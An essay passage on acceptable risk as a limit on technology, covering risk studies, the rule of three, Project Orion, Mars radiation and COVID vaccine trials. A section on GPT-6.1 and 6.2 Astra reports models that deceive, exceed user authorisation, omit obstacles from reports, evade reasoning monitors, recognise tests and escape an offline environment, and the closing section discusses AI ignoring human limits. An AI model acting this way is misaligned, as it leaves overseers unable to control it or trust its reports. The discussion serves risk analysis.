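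Price is the hardest obstacle to judge, because how cheap fusion must be depends on the price of other sources of electricity. A superintelligence that made fusion cheaper would probably make solar panels and batteries cheaper too, so fusion could work well and still supply very little of the world's electricity.

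## Limits set by the danger people will accept

Acceptable risk is the level of danger that people or institutions will tolerate for a given benefit. They can block a technology that exceeds this level, even if physical law allows it and somebody can afford it. For example, a fusion plant that sold cheap electricity would still need neighbours willing to live near it. More intelligence might not help, because people can fully understand a danger and still refuse it.

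### Chosen and imposed dangers

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure acceptable risk in a 1969 article in *Science*. He assumed that trial and error leads a society to a reasonable balance between the dangers and benefits of each technology, so that death statistics show how much danger people accept. For each activity, he compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he estimated from what people spent on the activity or earned from it.

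People seemed to accept roughly a thousand times more danger from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as electric power. The danger they accepted also grew with about the cube of the benefit, so they accepted about eight times the danger for twice the benefit. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station. By his reasoning, if the public accepts those deaths, it should accept a nuclear plant that causes fewer.

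But death statistics can't show whether people knew about a danger or could refuse it. Millions of people smoked before anyone had good evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. Starr's curves also depended heavily on how one handled the data, as Otway and Cohen (1975) found when they reanalyzed them in *Revealed Preferences*.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 residents of Eugene, Oregon, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought many of the risks were already too high, which contradicts the idea that society had found a balance. Their answers also depended on things a death rate doesn't measure, such as whether a danger was new, dreaded or able to kill many people at once. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, contrast this approach with that of the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, whose models of risk used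 only the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

### Why no formula gives a neutral answer

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) examined the main ways of deciding how safe is safe enough: expert judgement, comparison with risks that people already tolerate, and formal calculation of costs and benefits. It found that all of them involve value judgements. This is partly because people choose between options, and danger is only one feature of each. Doctors may accept a drug that kills one patient in a thousand if the disease kills half of those who go without it. Once a safer drug appears, the old one becomes unacceptable, although it is as dangerous as before.

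Even measuring a danger involves a choice. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became safer as measured by deaths per million tonnes of coal, but more dangerous as measured by deaths per thousand miners, because each miner was digging much more coal. Both figures are correct, but a mine owner might prefer the first and a miner the second. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic (1997) compares assessing risk to a game whose rules people have to negotiate for each problem, to explain why technical approaches so often fail to settle disputes about radiation and chemicals.

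In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that the usual objections to weighing risks, costs and benefits numerically don't undermine its value, even for environmentalists, who have often distrusted it. A calculation at least makes its assumptions easier to find. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 in pay. An economist would infer that they value preventing one death among 10,000 workers at $10 million, and would reject a $50 million smoke filter that saves one life. But the people breathing the smoke weren't paid to accept the risk. Someone who thinks a death from an imposed risk should count ten times as much would buy the filter, and more arithmetic can't settle whether they or the economist is right.

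### Eight billion mice

Sometimes nobody can find out how large the danger is. In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but can't answer with it. His best-known example was the effect of low-dose radiation on mice. A dose of 30 rem roughly doubles their natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 0.15 rem, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, should raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg reported that detecting this increase would take about eight billion mice at 95 percent confidence, or 195 million at 60 percent.

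The number is so large because a small effect is hard to tell from chance. Suppose a share p of unexposed mice carry a new mutation, and radiation raises that share by a fraction ε. A group of N exposed mice will then contain about εpN extra mutants, but the difference between two such groups varies by about √(2pN) through chance alone. For the extra mutants to be z times as numerous as this variation, each group needs about

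N = 2z² / (ε²p)

mice. At Oak Ridge, geneticists who watched seven genes found a new natural mutation in about one mouse in 19,000. With that rate, an ε of 0.005 and a z of 1.645 (the value for 95 percent confidence), each group needs about four billion mice, which agrees with Weinberg's total.

His question has since become much easier to answer. Biologists can now read a mouse's whole genome, and they typically find a couple of dozen new mutations in each mouse, where the earlier method found one in every 19,000 mice. With 25 mutations per mouse, the same formula gives a total of about 17,000 mice. That figure is optimistic, since radiation doesn't cause every type of mutation equally often, and counting mutations doesn't show how many people would fall ill. Still, better measurement has made the experiment practical, though expensive.

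### The rule of three

Rare failures raise a similar problem. If a machine fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below some value, a tester needs enough successful trials that a machine with that failure rate would have got through them only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, for small p this gives

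p ≈ 3/n

The statistical rule of three implies that showing a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the required number to about 4.7 million.

Weinberg also suggested that measuring the chance of an accident expected only once in ten million years per reactor would require building a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years. The world's reactors have so far run for a combined total of about 20,000 years. Self-driving cars are a less extreme case. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

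Engineers avoid running so many trials by calculating the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two safety systems each fail once in a thousand times, and a disaster requires both to fail, the chance of disaster is one in a million, and testers need only about 3,000 trials of each system. This holds only if the failures are independent. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, and engineers thought it practically impossible to lose them all. In 1989, one engine's fan broke apart over Iowa, and the pieces cut the lines of all three. A superintelligence might well have noticed that the lines ran close together near that engine, but it could not have been sure of noticing every such connection. The three million trials are needed to test for any it missed.

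### Project Orion

Project Orion began in 1958 at General Atomic in San Diego. The plan was to propel a spaceship by throwing hundreds of small nuclear bombs out of the back, one after another, and letting the blasts push against a heavy plate on shock absorbers. Such a ship could have carried thousands of tonnes, far more than any chemical rocket. In 1959 a small model powered by ordinary explosives flew about as high as a twenty-storey building. The physicists, who included Freeman Dyson, hoped to visit Saturn by 1970.

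A launch from the ground would have spread radioactive fallout. Dyson's estimates of the resulting cancer deaths ranged from less than one to about ten per launch. That was far fewer than the deaths caused by the bomb tests of the time, but the victims could have been anywhere in the world and would not have agreed to the risk. By then researchers were finding radioactive strontium from bomb tests in children's teeth, and the public had become much less willing to accept fallout.

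In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests, so Orion's peaceful purpose didn't exempt it. Better design wouldn't have solved the problem either. The physicists had ideas for cleaner bombs, and a chemical rocket could have lifted the ship above the atmosphere first, but the treaty forbids even a perfectly clean explosion in orbit.

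The project ended in 1965. Dyson, who had supported the treaty, wrote that for the first time in modern history, politics had suppressed a major expansion of human technology. He also blamed NASA, which had committed itself to other rockets, and the Air Force, which never found a convincing military use for the ship. A government that badly wanted Orion might have tried to negotiate an exception.

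### Radiation on the way to Mars

NASA limits an astronaut's career radiation dose to 600 millisieverts. It based this limit on the dose that would give a 35-year-old woman an average risk of about 3 percent of eventually dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. Since 2022 it has applied the same limit to all astronauts.

In 2011 and 2012 an instrument inside the spacecraft carrying the Curiosity rover to Mars measured about 1.84 millisieverts a day. At that rate an astronaut would reach the limit after 326 days in deep space. On the surface, where the planet blocks half the sky and the thin atmosphere helps a little, the rover later measured about 0.64 millisieverts a day. NASA's plan for a 750-day trip with 30 days on the surface would therefore give each astronaut

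720 × 1.84 + 30 × 0.64 ≈ 1,340 millisieverts

or more than twice the limit. The true dose would depend on the ship's shielding and on the Sun, whose magnetic field keeps out more cosmic rays when it is active.

Greater intelligence could help by producing a faster engine, which would shorten the exposure, and medicine that might prevent some of the cancers. It could also help researchers find out how harmful cosmic rays are, which they know much less about than the harm from X-rays. A higher exposure limit would also allow the trip. The European and Russian space agencies have used a career limit of 1,000 millisieverts, and NASA can grant a waiver from its own limit. NASA already accepts comparable dangers of other kinds. Two of its 135 Space Shuttle flights, about 1.5 percent, killed everyone on board. Many astronauts would presumably accept a few percent more risk of cancer decades later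 to walk on Mars. Whether their employer should let them is partly a question about consent, which a better measurement of cosmic rays wouldn't answer.

### Designed in two days, tested for months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. On 13 January, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the design of a vaccine, helped by years of earlier work on related viruses. US regulators authorised it on 18 December. A faster designer could have shortened those eleven months by at most two days.

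Much of the rest went on testing. After smaller trials had looked for an effective dose and obvious harm, Moderna began giving 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo on 27 July. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus in their ordinary lives. By late November 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, against 11 in the equally large vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about

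1 − 11/185 ≈ 94%

of cases.

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed a quicker method, in which researchers would vaccinate a small number of young, healthy volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Supporters pointed out that people are allowed to donate a kidney to a stranger, which kills roughly one donor in 3,000, and that the danger to young volunteers was probably similar. Each week of earlier vaccination could save thousands of lives. Tens of thousands of people volunteered through the campaign group 1Day Sooner.

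Opponents answered that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, and that results from healthy people in their twenties might not apply to the elderly. Preparing a suitable dose of virus would also take months, so the method might save less time than its supporters hoped. The first study of this kind began in London in March 2021, after several vaccines were in use, and did not test a vaccine. Of its 36 volunteers, 18 became infected and none had a serious reaction. That is reassuring, but by the logic of the rule of three, 18 infections without serious harm rule out only a rate of serious harm above about 15 percent.

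Even the large trials could miss rare harms. Researchers who gave a vaccine to 15,000 people could not detect side effects much rarer than one case in 5,000. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in about one recipient in 100,000, but doctors recognised this only after millions had received it.

Knowledge did shorten later tests. Once researchers understood which antibody levels protected people, American regulators could authorise an updated Covid booster in August 2022 without waiting for a trial that counted infections among people given that exact version. A superintelligence that could predict how the immune system responds might shorten the first round of tests in the same way, provided it had a record of correct predictions that regulators could check.

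### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Software developers can run millions of trials far faster than drug companies can, but they also have to decide how much danger is acceptable. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what its users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off.

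Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", giving up less often on difficult tasks, but that this persistence also makes a model more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had not eliminated this behaviour, so it was evidently choosing how much of it to accept.

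Around the same time, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because a different model had reached the internet from a supposedly offline environment. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs.

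On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its rival Anthropic was due to go public days later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as people intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards to compensate.

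Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so the problem had not gone away. OpenAI hasn't published a direct comparison of the two versions or a numerical threshold for release, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved enough to meet the old standard or the company had become willing to accept more risk. OpenAI did delay the release, but only briefly, and a competitor's progress gave it a reason not to wait longer.

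Millions of quick trials may not be enough to measure the danger either. OpenAI could in principle show that a model exceeds its authority in fewer than one task in a million by running three million tasks and finding no violations. But this rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, three million clean results might be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Greater intelligence could therefore make this danger harder to measure, if it helps models recognise tests.

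### Safer machines, or more persuasive ones

Greater intelligence can move this kind of limit by making technologies safer, since people often accept a technology once it becomes safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. At the old rate, today's number of flights would kill more than ten thousand passengers a year, which few people would tolerate. Engineers learned much of what made flying safer from crashes, so thought alone did not produce the improvement. But a machine can also be safer by design from the start, which is why American regulators plan lighter rules for fusion than for fission.

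Greater intelligence can also persuade people to accept a danger without reducing it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to live beside an untested reactor, and the study doesn't show that AI could persuade a town to accept one. But it suggests that public refusal may be easier to overcome than sceptics assume.

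Whether that would be an improvement depends on how the system did it. If people fear a vaccine because of a false rumour, correcting the rumour moves the limit to where they would have put it themselves. But in an earlier experiment with almost 77,000 participants, Hackenburg's group found that the techniques that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. If a system misled people, they would be accepting a danger they didn't know about, as smokers once did.

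### Could a better reasoner find the right level of danger?

Suppose a crewed flight to Mars has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone on board. A superintelligence might reduce that to 2 percent, or discover that it was really 8. Neither result shows whether landing on Mars is worth the risk. David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality tend to slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first.

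Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, there may be a correct answer about how much danger to accept, and a better reasoner should be more likely to find it, as it would with a theorem. Derek Parfit defended a form of realism in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that truths about reasons, like mathematical truths, need not be part of the physical world, and he hoped that people who thought carefully enough would come to agree. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by the PhilPapers Foundation, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

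J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that there are no objective values. He thought such values would be very strange, since merely knowing about one would have to give a person a reason to act, whatever that person wanted. He also thought that differences in people's ways of life explain moral disagreement better than the idea that some people perceive moral facts badly. On this view, a superintelligence could work out what follows from someone's values but couldn't discover which values are correct.

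Agreement among very capable AI systems would be some evidence for Parfit's view, but only if the systems had started from different values. Systems that learned from much the same human writing could agree for that reason alone.

A better reasoner could be useful even if Mackie was right, because people's choices about danger are often inconsistent by their own standards. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year for the same money by moving it from expensive safety measures to cheap ones. Some of the inconsistency may be deliberate, though. A town might willingly spend more to prevent a death from factory smoke than one from mountaineering because, as Starr noticed, people accept more danger from activities they choose. The extra deaths would then result partly from a value that people really hold.

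Even if a superintelligence found the correct answer, it would still have to convince the public or the government. Regulators who couldn't follow a correct moral argument would have trouble telling it from a clever mistake, and they would have no program to check it, as they would for a proof in Lean.

### Those who don't accept the limit

These limits apply only to agents who share a judgement about danger or can be made to obey it, so a limit that one researcher can ignore doesn't cap what can be achieved, even if most people accept it. France and China didn't sign the 1963 treaty and kept testing bombs in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Either could have launched an Orion without violating it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, which nearly all of his colleagues considered far too dangerous. A court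 later sent him to prison, but the girls had already been born.

An AI system might not accept such a limit either. Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligence might understand human views about danger in detail and give them no weight. Even if Parfit was right about moral truth, a system could know that truth without caring about it. AI systems already cross boundaries that people set for them. Since July 2026 OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the September incident, according to Mint, monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. People can enforce a limit on a machine only if they notice when the machine breaks it and can still stop the machine, and a superintelligence would presumably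 be better at preventing both.

This objection shows that acceptable risk is not a ceiling, but ignoring the risks people will accept gains less than one might expect. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after trials on only 76 people. Mass vaccination in Moscow began on 5 December, only three days before Britain's, partly because factories had struggled to make enough doses. Most large projects also need suppliers, staff and customers, many of whom can refuse to take part. A system that controlled its own factories and robots would depend on them much less.

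Even an agent that cared nothing for human lives would still lose equipment when its dangerous experiments failed. To save time and money, the Soviet Union never test-fired the complete first stage of its N1 Moon rocket on the ground. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972, one of them destroying the launch pad, and the programme ended without reaching orbit.
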